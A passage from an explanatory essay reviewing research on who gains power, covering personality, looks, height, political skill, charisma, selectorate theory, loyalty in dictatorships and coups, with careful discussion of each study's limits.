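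Disagreeable students did not end up with more power. Those 1 SD above average in disagreeableness later had 0.05 SD more power than average in the first study and 0.02 SD more in the second, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Students 1 SD above average in extraversion had 0.25 and 0.24 SD more power. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones. The results for disagreeableness were much the same for men and women and in large and small organisations. University grades didn't predict power either among the 317 participants whose grades the researchers had.

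The second study also examined why disagreeableness made no difference. Participants and their colleagues rated four kinds of behaviour at work.

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with disagreeableness as a student | Correlation with extraversion as a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
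| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Competent, such as being highly effective at the job | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

Disagreeable people were more aggressive, and aggressive people had more power. But disagreeable people were also less helpful and generous, which was associated with having less power. Anderson and colleagues estimate that 1 SD of disagreeableness raised power by 0.11 SD through intimidation and lowered it by 0.16 SD through worse relationships with colleagues, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Extraverts engaged more in all four behaviors in the table. Of these, building alliances was the most closely related to power and intimidation was the least useful.

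This explanation is less secure than the main result, because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time. Instead of gaining power by intimidating others, people may feel freer to intimidate once they have power. Participants also chose which colleagues rated them, and probably avoided those who disliked them.

The main result has limits too. In the first study, the researchers reached 1,558 former students, and about a third replied. They had gone to selective universities, and the researchers excluded those who worked for themselves or in organisations with fewer than five employees, so the study provides little evidence about founders. The estimates are also compatible with disagreeableness giving a small advantage. In the first study, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.14. If it were, someone 1 SD above average in disagreeableness would be about three times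 as likely as someone 1 SD below to reach a post that one person in 10,000 holds. The study is good evidence that nastiness doesn't help much in ordinary careers, but it doesn't rule out an advantage at the very top.

### Senators

Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues studied U.S. senators in *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2015). According to Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power*, they collected 502 videos of speeches by all 151 senators who served between 1989 and 1998. Trained coders watched the first minute of each speech for signs of virtues such as courage and wisdom, and of vices such as psychopathy. The researchers measured influence by how well a senator could get colleagues to co-sponsor a bill, leaving out bills that most of the Senate had signed as a gesture.

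Virtuous senators gained influence after they took on leadership roles, while those who showed signs of vice, psychopathy in particular, gained none or lost some. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, the more Machiavellian senators may have had power early in their careers, but courageous and wise ones had the most influence as they moved up.

One minute of a speech is weak evidence of character, and a senator may look calm and wise because colleagues already listen to him. All the senators in the study had won an election, so it can't show whether vices help people win one. They might, since most voters know a candidate only from a distance, and narcissists make their best impression on people who don't know them well. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that his own findings don't directly address electoral politics either, though he expects disagreeable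 politicians to have trouble keeping allies.

### Why people still think the ruthless win

Disagreeable people reach powerful positions about as often as agreeable ones, so successful bullies are easy to find, and they make better stories. According to ThinkND's *A More Positive Path to Power*, Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson attributes his rise to an "unquenchable thirst for domination". The British magazine *The Psychologist* mentions *Glengarry Glen Ross* and *The Apprentice* as sources of the idea that a drive to dominate brings power. Anderson and colleagues quote a journalist who imagined readers of Steve Jobs's biography concluding that they should behave worse.

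People may also be generalising from a correct observation, since aggressive behaviour is associated with power at work. They are less likely to notice the bullies who lost their colleagues' support and never rose, because those people are not famous.

Some of the belief may come from leaders' own accounts. Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissism correlated at 0.29 with leaders' ratings of their own effectiveness, but only at 0.04 with their supervisors' ratings. A narcissist who explains his success in a memoir or an interview is therefore likely to overrate both the success and the qualities he credits for it.

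Finally, Anderson and colleagues suggest that some powerful people are nasty because of their position, and there is other evidence that power changes how people behave. But their own data give this idea little support. They also measured personality in 2018, when participants already had whatever power they were going to have in the study, and disagreeable people still had no more power than others. Perhaps ordinary managers don't have enough power to be corrupted by it, or perhaps they behave worse but don't admit it on a questionnaire.

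### Places without law or elections

All of this evidence comes from settings with laws, contracts and other employers. Colleagues who dislike a bully can stop helping him or find another job, which is part of why bullying hurts the bully. In a militia or a dictatorship, people may be too afraid to do either. Intimidation might then help the bully more and hurt him less, giving ruthless people an advantage they lack in an office.

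The opposite could also be true. A warlord who alienates his allies may lose his life as well as his position, so he may need their goodwill more than a manager does. There is little data on either argument. In the closest test, Anderson and colleagues asked participants how harsh, selfish and suspicious their organisation's culture was. Disagreeable people did slightly better in the harsher organisations in both studies, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and conditions in even a harsh American company are very different from those in a civil war.

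There have been many cruel dictators, but they are only the ones who succeeded, like famous founders. Nobody knows how many equally cruel men died as junior officers or failed rebels. To find out whether cruelty helped, researchers would have to measure the personalities of recruits to a militia or ruling party before any of them had risen, then follow them for decades, as Anderson and colleagues did with students. There seems to be no such study.

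## Appearance, social skill and charisma

Extraverts reach positions of power more often than introverts, and narcissists make their best impression on people who have just met them. Both findings suggest that first impressions help decide who gains power. Most voters never meet the politicians they choose, so they know little about them beyond their face, voice and way of speaking. Psychologists and economists have tested how much these traits help a candidate, and whether they predict how well the candidate would do the job.

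### Faces and elections

In 2005 the Princeton psychologist Alexander Todorov and three colleagues showed people black-and-white photographs of the winner and runner-up in races for the US Congress and asked which of the two looked more competent. The researchers discarded a judgement if the participant recognised either face. The candidate who looked more competent won 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House races, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Participants who saw the faces for only one second still picked 67.6% of the Senate winners.

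Ratings of a candidate's face for competence, intelligence and leadership predicted the vote, but ratings for honesty, trustworthiness, likeability and charisma did not. Among candidates who looked equally competent, attractiveness made almost no difference.

These results don't prove that faces win votes. Well-funded candidates can pay for better photographs, and a party that expects to win a seat may find it easier to recruit a presentable candidate. Incumbents usually win, and their faces may seem familiar even to people who can't place them.

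Antonakis and Dalgas, in *Predicting Elections*, dealt with some of these problems by using official photographs of 57 pairs of candidates from the French parliamentary run-offs of 2002. They kept only races in which the sitting member lost, so familiarity could not have favoured the winners. The judges, all living in Switzerland, were 684 students, none of whom recognised any of the candidates, and 681 children aged 5 to 13. The children played a computer game about sailing from Troy to Ithaca and then chose which of two faces they would want as captain of their boat.

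The children chose the election winner 64% of the time, and the students 60%. The better-known figures from this study, 71% and 72%, come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the pairs. The raw figures are lower than Todorov's, but they are based on individual guesses, which are noisier than a group's combined view of each race.

Children have hardly any experience of politicians, so they can't have learned from experience which kinds of face belong to good ones. Adults chose much as the children did, so Antonakis and Dalgas argue that voters probably don't draw on such experience either, and that voters give too little weight to what they know about candidates' performance.

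### Which voters looks sway

If people use looks as a substitute for knowledge, looks should matter most to voters who know little about politics but often see the candidates. *Looking the Part* (Lenz and Lawson, 2011) tested this on the 2006 American elections by combining a large survey of voters with ratings of the candidates' faces, which students had made weeks before the vote. The table shows the results for the least informed quarter of voters. Each figure is a candidate's gain in vote share when another 10% of the raters think the candidate looks more competent than the opponent.

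| Race | Voters who watch little television | Voters who watch a lot of television |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Senate | 4.0 points | 5.5 points |

Good-looking candidates gained most among uninformed people who watch a lot of television, while television made no consistent difference among better-informed voters. This pattern is hard to explain without an effect of looks. If good-looking candidates won only because they worked harder and had better photographers, their advantage should not have been largest in the first group. But Lenz and Lawson didn't decide who watched television, and heavy viewers may differ from other voters in ways the survey missed.

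In *Face Value?* (2017), Ahler and colleagues randomly gave some voters a ballot with the candidates' photographs and others a ballot without them. The photographs raised the vote for the better-looking candidates. In general elections, they affected only voters who knew little about politics. In primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, they also affected well-informed and strongly partisan voters. Informed voters seem to be less influenced by faces when party labels distinguish the candidates.

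Looks have a modest effect in big races. Lenz and Lawson's estimates imply that a Senate candidate with a typical advantage in looks (1 SD, or 20% more of the raters favoring their appearance) gains about 4 points of vote share among heavy television viewers and 2 points among light viewers. Candidates for governor, who get more news coverage, gain roughly 1 point among heavy viewers and nothing among light viewers. Gains of this size can decide only close races. Looks can matter far more when voters know nothing else about the candidates. In elections to urban development boards that Lenz and Lawson mention, the ballot carried photographs and the best-looking candidates had close to a 90% chance of winning.

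### Height

Popular writers often claim that the taller candidate nearly always wins the American presidency, but their figures depend on which elections they count. One book gives 80% for 1904 to 1980, and an article gives 100% for 1900 to 1968. Stulp, Buunk and colleagues (2012), in *Tall claims?*, mention a writer who mocked such claims by pointing out that the candidate with the longer surname won the popular vote in 20 of the 22 elections between 1876 and 1960.

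Stulp and colleagues used every presidential election for which they could compare the candidates' heights. The taller candidate won 26 of 45, or 58%, which could easily be chance. He won the popular vote in 28 of 42, which is unlikely to be chance, and the taller a president was relative to his main opponent, the larger his share of the vote (*r* = 0.39). The two results differ partly because the shorter candidate took office in all four elections in which the loser of the popular vote became president.

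Height seems to help politicians mainly in rising to the nomination, and much less in the final election. Presidents were on average 7.2 cm taller than white soldiers born around the same time, and the candidates they defeated were 7.0 cm taller than those soldiers. Presidents are about 1 SD taller than average. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for intelligence, an average of 1 SD among people as rare as one in a million implies a correlation of about 0.2 between height and success, a little weaker than the figure for intelligence.

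Height itself may not explain all of that correlation. Good childhood nutrition helps both the body and the brain to grow, so tall men may rise partly because they are cleverer. Lindqvist (2012), in *Height and Leadership*, tested this with Swedish army records for men born between 1965 and 1974. Men who were 10 cm taller were 2.2 percentage points more likely to be managers, a 27% increase for a man of average height. About half of this link disappeared when Lindqvist took account of the men's cognitive scores and the army psychologist's ratings. Also adjusting for family background made almost no further difference to the link.

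The remaining advantage of height could come from prejudice in favour of tall men, or from some quality that the army didn't measure. The data also cover ordinary managers, and in the Swedish records of chief executives height had much less weight than either of the two scores. Being short may affect earnings more than being tall. Lundborg, Nystedt and Rooth (*Height and Earnings*, 2014) studied 450,000 Swedish men and found that the pay advantage left after similar adjustments came from very short men, who earned little because they mostly worked in badly paid occupations.

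### Whether a competent face belongs to a competent person

The evidence that competent-looking candidates are more competent is poor, so it gives voters little reason to prefer them. Antonakis and Dalgas cite research showing that observers can't judge an adult's intelligence from the face. Lenz and Lawson describe the results for other traits as mixed, and when they wrote, nobody had examined whether better-looking politicians perform better in office.

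Graham, Harvey and Puri (2010), in *A Corporate Beauty Contest*, showed photographs of executives to nearly 2,000 people. The participants thought that chief executives looked more competent than other people, and that the heads of large firms looked more competent than the heads of small ones. Chief executives who looked competent also earned more. According to the published version (*A corporate beauty contest*, 2017), looking competent affected pay more than being attractive did.

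The participants' ratings of competence mostly reflected facial maturity, and they gave "baby-faced" executives lower scores. Other psychologists have found, however, that baby-faced people often have the opposite of the qualities their faces suggest. Graham and colleagues found no evidence that firms run by competent-looking people performed better, so boards seem to gain nothing if they pay for that look.

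This research depends on volunteers' opinions of photographs, which vary from one group to the next. *CEO Selection and Executive Appearance* cites two studies of borrowers, one of which found that attractive people were more creditworthy and the other no relation. Chief executives can also afford suits and photographers, so some may look competent because they got the job.

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used software to estimate the Big Five personality traits of 96,000 business school graduates from their LinkedIn photographs. The estimates predicted the rank of the school a person had attended, as well as pay, seniority and promotion. In the 2026 version, they report that the estimates predict careers about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background does, and that they are only weakly related to test scores.

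The researchers suggest that genes and hormones might shape both the face and the personality. *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school where two of them work, also mentions that people's character may be shaped by how others react to their faces. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* compares the method to the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and says that commercial tools that claim to measure personality are extremely unreliable. On the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen was impressed by the paper but could not explain in simple terms what the five traits are.

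The predictions could be accurate even if faces reveal nothing about character. If recruiters favour a certain kind of jaw for no good reason, software that detects the jaw will predict who gets hired and promoted. The evidence that faces show ability would be stronger if the software's estimates also predicted performance that was measured without anyone seeing the worker's face. Until someone shows this, the study better supports the idea that faces affect careers.

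### Political skill

Looks matter most among people who don't know each other well. Inside a party or a company, where colleagues deal with each other for years, other qualities matter more. The management researcher Gerald Ferris calls the main one *political skill*. He and his colleagues define it as the ability to understand other people at work and use that understanding to get them to act in ways that serve one's own aims or the organisation's.

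Their questionnaire divides political skill into four parts. Social astuteness is reading other people's motives correctly. Interpersonal influence is adapting one's manner to win over different people. Networking ability is making useful friends and allies. Apparent sincerity is seeming honest, which matters because people resist influence when they suspect a hidden motive. A minister who notices that a colleague feels overlooked, asks his advice in front of others and calls in the favour before a cabinet vote uses all four.

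*Political Skill and Work Outcomes* (Munyon, Summers and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of the existing studies. People with more political skill were more productive and had more successful careers, better reputations and more confidence in their own abilities. Political skill also predicted how well people did their jobs after the researchers controlled for the Big Five personality traits and general mental ability, so it isn't just another name for being clever or outgoing.

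A common weakness of evidence in this field is that people usually rate their own political skill, and someone who has just been promoted will readily agree that he is good at dealing with influential people. Supervisors often supply the performance ratings, and politically skilled employees are by definition good at impressing supervisors, so part of the link between political skill and performance may be successful flattery. This matters less for the question of who rises, because flattery can also win promotions. Colleagues' reports also link political skill to power. In the study of former students by Anderson and colleagues, building alliances was the behaviour most closely linked with power.

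### Two ideas of charisma

The sociologist Max Weber made *charisma* a term of social science in the early twentieth century. He distinguished three reasons people accept a ruler's authority: tradition, as under a hereditary king; law, which gives the ruler an office; and the belief that the ruler has extraordinary, almost superhuman gifts. Weber called the last of these charismatic authority, and his examples included prophets and war heroes. It lasts only while followers keep believing, so they may soon abandon a prophet whose predictions fail or a general who keeps losing. To outlive its leader, a charismatic movement must eventually turn the leader's personal authority into rules and offices.

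Weber's concept of charisma explains how someone can gain power without an inheritance or an office. But it is hard to use in research because Weber defines charisma by its effect on followers. This makes it true by definition that charismatic people win followers, and it means a researcher can't identify a charismatic person until that person has succeeded.

*Charisma: An Ill-Defined and Ill-Measured Gift* (2016), by Antonakis and three co-authors, raises this kind of objection and defines charisma as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". On this definition charisma is something a speaker does, and researchers can count it in a transcript without knowing how the audience reacted. It is also a matter of degree, so an otherwise dull speaker who uses a good metaphor in a staff meeting is being slightly charismatic. The definition leaves out some of what interested Weber,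 such as the devotion of people who would die for a leader, but it allows researchers to run experiments.

### Charismatic speaking and whether people can learn it

Antonakis and his colleagues identify twelve *charismatic leadership tactics*. Three concern delivery (an animated voice, facial expressions and gestures), and the other nine concern words. The table illustrates those nine with invented sentences from a mayor who wants her town to build a flood wall.

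| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Metaphor | "This town is a boat with a hole in it, and the council is arguing about the paint." |
| Story | "Last winter I helped a neighbour carry her wedding photographs upstairs as the water came in." |
| Contrast | "Don't ask what the wall will cost. Ask what the next flood will cost." |
| Rhetorical question | "How many times are we going to dry out the same school?" |
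| Three-part list | "We have the plans, the money and the builders." |
| Moral conviction | "It is wrong to leave people in houses that we know will flood." |
| Putting the group's feelings into words | "You are tired of promises, and so am I." |
| Setting a high goal | "We will finish this wall before the winter." |
| Expressing confidence that the group can reach it | "You rebuilt the market in six weeks, so I know you can do this." |

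Most of these tactics make a message easier to picture and remember. A good metaphor may also help a very clever leader get past the comprehension limit in Simonton's theory.

Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti (2011), in *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, tested whether people can learn charismatic tactics. They randomly assigned 34 middle managers to receive training or not, and had coworkers rate them before the training and three months after it. In a separate experiment, 41 business students gave a speech on video, learned the tactics and gave the speech again six weeks later, and independent assessors rated both versions. Across the two experiments, training raised ratings of charisma by about 0.6 SD, enough to move an average speaker past almost three-quarters of untrained ones. Speakers who seemed more charismatic also seemed more like leaders.

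The experiment with managers was small, and the one with students had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the same speech twice. Both relied on ratings, which don't show whether anyone behaves differently after hearing a charismatic speech.

For *Just Words? Just Speeches?* (2022), Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues hired temporary workers, who heard either a standard speech about the job or one full of charismatic tactics. Those who heard the charismatic speech produced about 17% more, an effect about as large as that of strong financial incentives. In laboratory games in which players chose how much to contribute to a common fund, charismatic speeches raised contributions by up to 19%, but the effect varied with the setting.

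These experiments show that charismatic speakers can get more work out of people who have already agreed to work for them. Persuading people to accept a leader in the first place may be harder, because rivals are making speeches too. Jacquart and Antonakis (2015) found that in American presidential elections, the candidates' charisma mattered most when the economy was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Voters seem to judge a government by its record unless that record is unclear, in which case they fall back on how leader-like the candidates appear.

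### Hitler's speeches and Atatürk's visits

If charismatic speeches can win power, Adolf Hitler should be the clearest example. His party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, and many contemporaries credited his speeches. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) collected records of his public appearances from 1927 to 1933 and examined five national elections. They compared the change in the Nazi vote in places where he had spoken with the change in similar places where he had not. Comparing vote totals alone would have been misleading, because the party sent him where it expected his visits to be most useful.

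Hitler's speeches made almost no difference to the vote, except in the presidential run-off of April 1932. They had a positive effect there, after a very short and one-sided campaign, but he still lost to Paul von Hindenburg. Selb and Munzert conclude that charismatic leaders may matter less to the success of populist movements than people assume.

A comparison between towns can't detect every effect of Hitler's speeches. Newspapers reported them all over Germany, and any effect that reached every town equally would not appear. His speaking had also helped him earlier, within the Nazi Party. He became its leader in 1921, when it was small, largely because he was the speaker who drew the crowds. Charisma may have helped him win a few thousand committed followers, while the economic crisis and the party's organisation did more to win millions of voters.

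Lydia Assouad (2020) found a larger effect in *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building*, a study of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Atatürk toured the country to promote a new national identity, which included a version of the language with Arabic and Persian words removed. Assouad measured how far people adopted this identity by their use of first names in the new "Pure Turkish". She compared districts before and after he visited them with districts he didn't visit, and found that the names became more common where he went. Her results suggest that he influenced people largely through local elites.

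Assouad's study is better evidence that a charismatic ruler can change a country once he has power than that charisma helps anyone gain it. Hitler was trying to win votes from people who could choose his opponents, whereas Atatürk already ruled a state with a single dominant party. A family that chose a patriotic name there risked nothing and might please local officials. A visit from a head of state can also bring money, new party branches and promotions for those who organise the welcome, and comparing districts can't easily separate these from the effect of the man himself.

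## Coalitions, enforcers and violence

Atatürk spread his new national identity largely through local elites, and every ruler depends on people like them. One person can't tax, guard or arrest millions. David Hume pointed out in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might rule his subjects by force, but he had to win over the soldiers who used that force. Anyone who wants to rule a country therefore needs the support of a limited number of people who can control the rest, much as Nikkie needed Yeroen's support in the chimpanzee colony at Arnhem. Political scientists have tried to work out how many supporters a ruler needs and what keeps them loyal.

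### The selectorate and the winning coalition

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the best-known theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). It describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate* (S) is everyone who has a formal part in choosing the ruler. The *winning coalition* (W) is the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. In a presidential election with two candidates, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is about half of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be several million party members, but the ruler needs the support of only a few hundred officials and generals.

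Rulers in the theory want to stay in office. They raise revenue and spend some of it on public goods, such as clean water or peace, which benefit everybody, and some on private goods, such as contracts and well-paid posts, which go only to the coalition. They keep the rest. Rivals always want the job, so a ruler must give coalition members just enough that they wouldn't do better by defecting, as the recorded talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explains (Harvard Growth Lab).

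The cheaper way to keep a coalition happy depends on its size. Suppose a ruler has 500,000 to spend on a water supply that is worth 150 to each person. A coalition of 100 would rather have the money, which is 5,000 each. A coalition of 5,000 would get only 100 each, so it would rather have the water. This would explain why democracies provide more public goods, even if elected leaders are no kinder or cleverer than dictators.

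Supporters' loyalty depends on W/S, the size of the ruler's coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, the group from which the coalition is drawn. Suppose a ruler has revenue of 1,000,000, shares all of it among his coalition, and has a selectorate of 10,000. If he falls, the next ruler picks a coalition of the same size at random from the same selectorate.

| | Small coalition | Large coalition |
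|---|---|---|
| Supporters the ruler needs (W) | 100 | 5,000 |
| Payment to each supporter | 10,000 | 200 |
| Chance of a place under the next ruler (W/S) | 1% | 50% |
| Average payment under the next ruler | 100 | 100 |
| What a defector gives up on average | 9,900 | 100 |

The average payment under the next ruler is the same in both cases, because it is the revenue divided by the size of the selectorate. But a member of the small coalition gives up 99% of his income by defecting, while a member of the large one gives up half of a much smaller income.

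The ruler can therefore keep a small coalition loyal without sharing everything. Suppose supporters value a payment next year at 90% of the same payment this year, so that receiving *x* every year is worth 10*x* today. A rival who gives away all the revenue in his first year can offer each of the 100 supporters 10,000. He can't credibly promise to keep them after that, so from the second year they have only a 1% chance of receiving *x*. A supporter is indifferent between the ruler and the rival when 10*x* = 10,000 + 0.01 × 9*x*, which makes *x* about 1,009. The ruler can pay all 100 supporters for about 101,000 and keep 899,000. With 5,000 supporters, the rival can offer each only 200, but each has a 50% chance of receiving *x* in later years, so the equation is 10*x* = 200 + 0.5 × 9*x*. Each supporter then needs only about 36, but together they cost 182,000.

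A challenger facing a small coalition has to win over only 100 people, but each of them has a great deal to lose.

The example's least realistic assumption is that the next ruler chooses a coalition at random. A general who brings a tank division is far more useful than an average party member, so his chance of a place is much better than 1%. But the example also leaves out that plotters who fail often lose their lives as well as their incomes.

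### What the evidence for the theory is worth

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested the theory on data from many countries, and larger coalitions seemed to go with better government on almost every measure. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in the statistics. W, the measure of coalition size, has a correlation of about 0.8 with democracy, so a fair test has to hold democracy constant. The original analysis controlled only for the part of democracy that W didn't predict, which attributed to W everything the two have in common. Clarke and Stone prove that this gives the same result for W as leaving democracy out altogether.

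They then repeated the analysis with democracy included properly. Larger coalitions now went with lower government spending instead of higher. Of 70 results in the book's two central chapters, 28 were no longer statistically significant and 5 significantly contradicted the original finding. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years to life expectancy is more than four times too high, so the real figure would be about three years at most.

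In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted Clarke and Stone's statistical point but not their conclusion. In new tests, W (the size of the winning coalition) had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more of the variance than the rest of democracy did for 25 of them. Clarke and Stone control for democracy with a rating that overlaps heavily with W, while Morrow and colleagues control only for the elements of democracy that are not part of W. The tests by Morrow and colleagues may therefore show little more than that the parts of democracy that make up W are the important ones, although that is worth knowing.

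Neither set of tests provides much evidence about loyalty. The theory predicts loyalty from W/S, but W takes only five values in the data and S only three, and Clarke and Stone report that W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99. Data like these can't show whether supporters are loyal because the coalition is small or because the selectorate is large.

Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson (2015) argue in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* that many dictatorships have no effective rule for choosing the ruler, so it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition. They add that the book measures both groups badly, which undermines its findings on how long rulers survive, and that its assumptions are narrower than those of earlier writers on the selectorate. They call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. In *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, Hanson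 and Gallagher (2012) point to East Asian autocracies that provided public goods although their rulers relied on small coalitions.

These criticisms weaken the theory's predictions about policy more than its starting point. A ruler clearly has to keep certain people on his side, even if outsiders can't count them until some leave and he loses power.

### Loyal servants and able ones

A ruler who depends on a few people has reason to worry about how clever they are. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011), presents a model in which competent ministers are more dangerous to a ruler because they are better at judging which plots against him will succeed.

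A made-up example shows why. Suppose a minister earns 10 if he stays loyal. A plotter offers him 15 for his help, but the minister gets nothing if the plot fails, and only one plotter in three is strong enough to win even with his help. A minister who can't tell strong plotters from weak ones expects 15 × 1/3, or 5, from joining, so he always stays loyal. A minister who can tell them apart joins only the strong ones, so the first strong plotter overthrows the ruler.

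The ruler can't easily solve this with bigger rewards or harsher punishments, because he has to survive to deliver either. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, hire mediocre but loyal people. A secure ruler can appoint able ministers because he faces few strong plotters. In a Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two calls this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is no use for precise forecasts.

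Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Any new ruler will need good administrators, so they have little to fear from a change of ruler and little reason to take risks for the current one. In the terms of the selectorate example, an able official's chance of a place under the next ruler is much better than W/S. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev (2015) disagree that rulers want mediocrity. They argue that a ruler should always hire skilled guardians and limit the resources he gives them, and that he would hire incompetent ones only by mistake.

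The best data come from Argentina, where the army ruled from 1976 to 1983. For *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), Scharpf and Gläßel collected the records of all 4,287 officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit that directed the kidnapping, torture and killing of thousands of people. An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving there if he graduated at the top of his class and a 9% chance if he graduated at the bottom. This pattern implies that about two thirds of the battalion's officers came from the lower half of their class.

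Scharpf and Gläßel explain this by the officers' careers. The army forced out officers it repeatedly passed over for promotion, and officers with poor grades rarely got the advanced training that led to senior posts. The secret police offered them another chance. The work was so unpleasant that better officers avoided it, and doing it showed commitment to the regime. Battalion members benefited, staying in the army about 16 months longer than comparable officers and retiring at higher ranks. Inside the battalion, the weakest graduates were more likely to go to the department that did the kidnapping, and academy grades no longer predicted promotion.

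This fits Egorov and Sonin's prediction but doesn't confirm their explanation. The records list who served but not who applied, so the battalion may have been full of weak officers because they volunteered, regardless of what the generals preferred. Class rank is also an imperfect measure of ability, since about a fifth of the final grade came from athletics and discipline. An officer of the Greek military police did say openly, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities," but he was only one man, and he was talking about recruiting in another country.

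The generals who ruled Argentina were a different group from the men who carried out their violence. Cadets at the top of their class were much more likely to become generals, the rank from which the army's leaders came, while most of those at the bottom left the army in the middle ranks. Academic failure pushed some officers into serving those leaders as enforcers in the secret police, which saved their careers but seldom led to the top.

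The pattern may not hold everywhere. Scharpf and Gläßel expect that dictators with several competing security services care more about skill, and that stable, less violent regimes attract better officers. Their essay *The secret police playbook* introduces a book that adds the cases of Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and The Gambia, and argues against the common belief that such organisations consist mainly of fanatics.

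### How autocrats lose power

Most dictators who are forced out are overthrown by people they worked with. According to Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), roughly two thirds of the dictators who ruled between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means. Insiders overthrew more than two thirds of these, while popular uprisings removed only about a tenth. Other counts differ because researchers define a coup differently, but coups are the main danger in all of them. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a self-published study, cites one dataset with 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024 and another with only about 145 irregular exits from 1945 to 2015, more than half of them by coup.

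According to Svolik, a dictator has to control the population and share power with the elites who help him do it. These two problems are connected because an army strong enough to put down a revolt is also strong enough to remove the dictator. In a newer model described by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, the dictator's right-hand man can also try to replace him in a coup.

At first a new dictator's allies can usually remove him. He tries to reduce that power a little at a time, for example by putting his own people in charge of appointments or the police. The allies' only real deterrent is the threat of a coup, which is dangerous for them, so they may let small steps pass. If he gets away with enough of them, the threat disappears and he can rule alone for decades. Stalin became the Communist Party's general secretary in 1922, which gave him control over many appointments. By the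 end of 1940 every other member of the Politburo that Lenin left behind was dead, most of them on Stalin's orders. In Svolik's account, regular meetings and fixed terms, as in China before Xi Jinping, protect the elite by making attempts to seize power easier to see. A talent for small, well-timed steps would help a dictator a great deal, and no intelligence or personality test measures it directly.

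Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated each leader's risk of a revolution and a coup from facts such as the leader's health. They found that leaders tend to liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and to narrow the circle of power when the elites are. In their earlier article *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, they argue that a ruler's response to a possible revolution depends partly on where the government gets its money. A ruler who relies on oil revenue loses little by suppressing free assembly, while one who taxes people's work has more reason to appease them.

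### Coups as guesses about other officers

Even seizing power by force in a coup takes a great deal of cooperation. Naunihal Singh interviewed people who took part in a series of coup attempts in Ghana for *Seizing Power* (2014). He argues that a coup is more like a coordination problem than a battle or an election among officers, because each officer wants to be on the winning side and almost nobody wants to fight his own colleagues.

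A colonel who hears on the radio that the government has fallen has to decide whether to join the coup. If he picks the losing side, he may go to prison or be shot. If his regiment is too small to decide the result, his choice won't change which government he lives under, so his opinion of the two hardly affects it. He should join if he thinks the coup has a better than even chance. That depends on what he expects the other colonels to do, and they are making the same guess about him. A government that most officers support can therefore fall if they come to believe it has already fallen.

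Coup plotters hurry to seize the broadcasting station so they can confidently announce that the coup is succeeding. Every officer then hears the claim and knows that the others have heard it too. Defenders can use broadcasts the same way. When Spanish officers stormed parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to say that he opposed them, and the coup soon collapsed.

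Singh found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by middle-ranking officers, which succeed more often than those led from the lower ranks. Other officers expect people to obey a general, and he can call a meeting without arousing suspicion. Rank therefore helps a man seize power for reasons that have little to do with his courage or intelligence. Jerry Rawlings, a flight lieutenant in Ghana, was one exception. He led a mutiny in May 1979 that failed, but his defiance at his trial won admirers among the soldiers, who freed him and put him in power within weeks.

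Singh's evidence is limited because interviews include only the plotters who survived, and people tend to remember such events in their own favour. But his theory explains how a few hundred men sometimes take over a state whose army has tens of thousands, which a comparison of weapons can't. The theory also depends on soldiers being able to change sides, which automated enforcers might never do.

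### Bandits who settle down

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) describes how rule could begin where there is no state. Olson, an economist, had been reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country, and was puzzled that people in one area seemed to prefer a warlord who taxed them heavily to the roaming gangs he had driven out.

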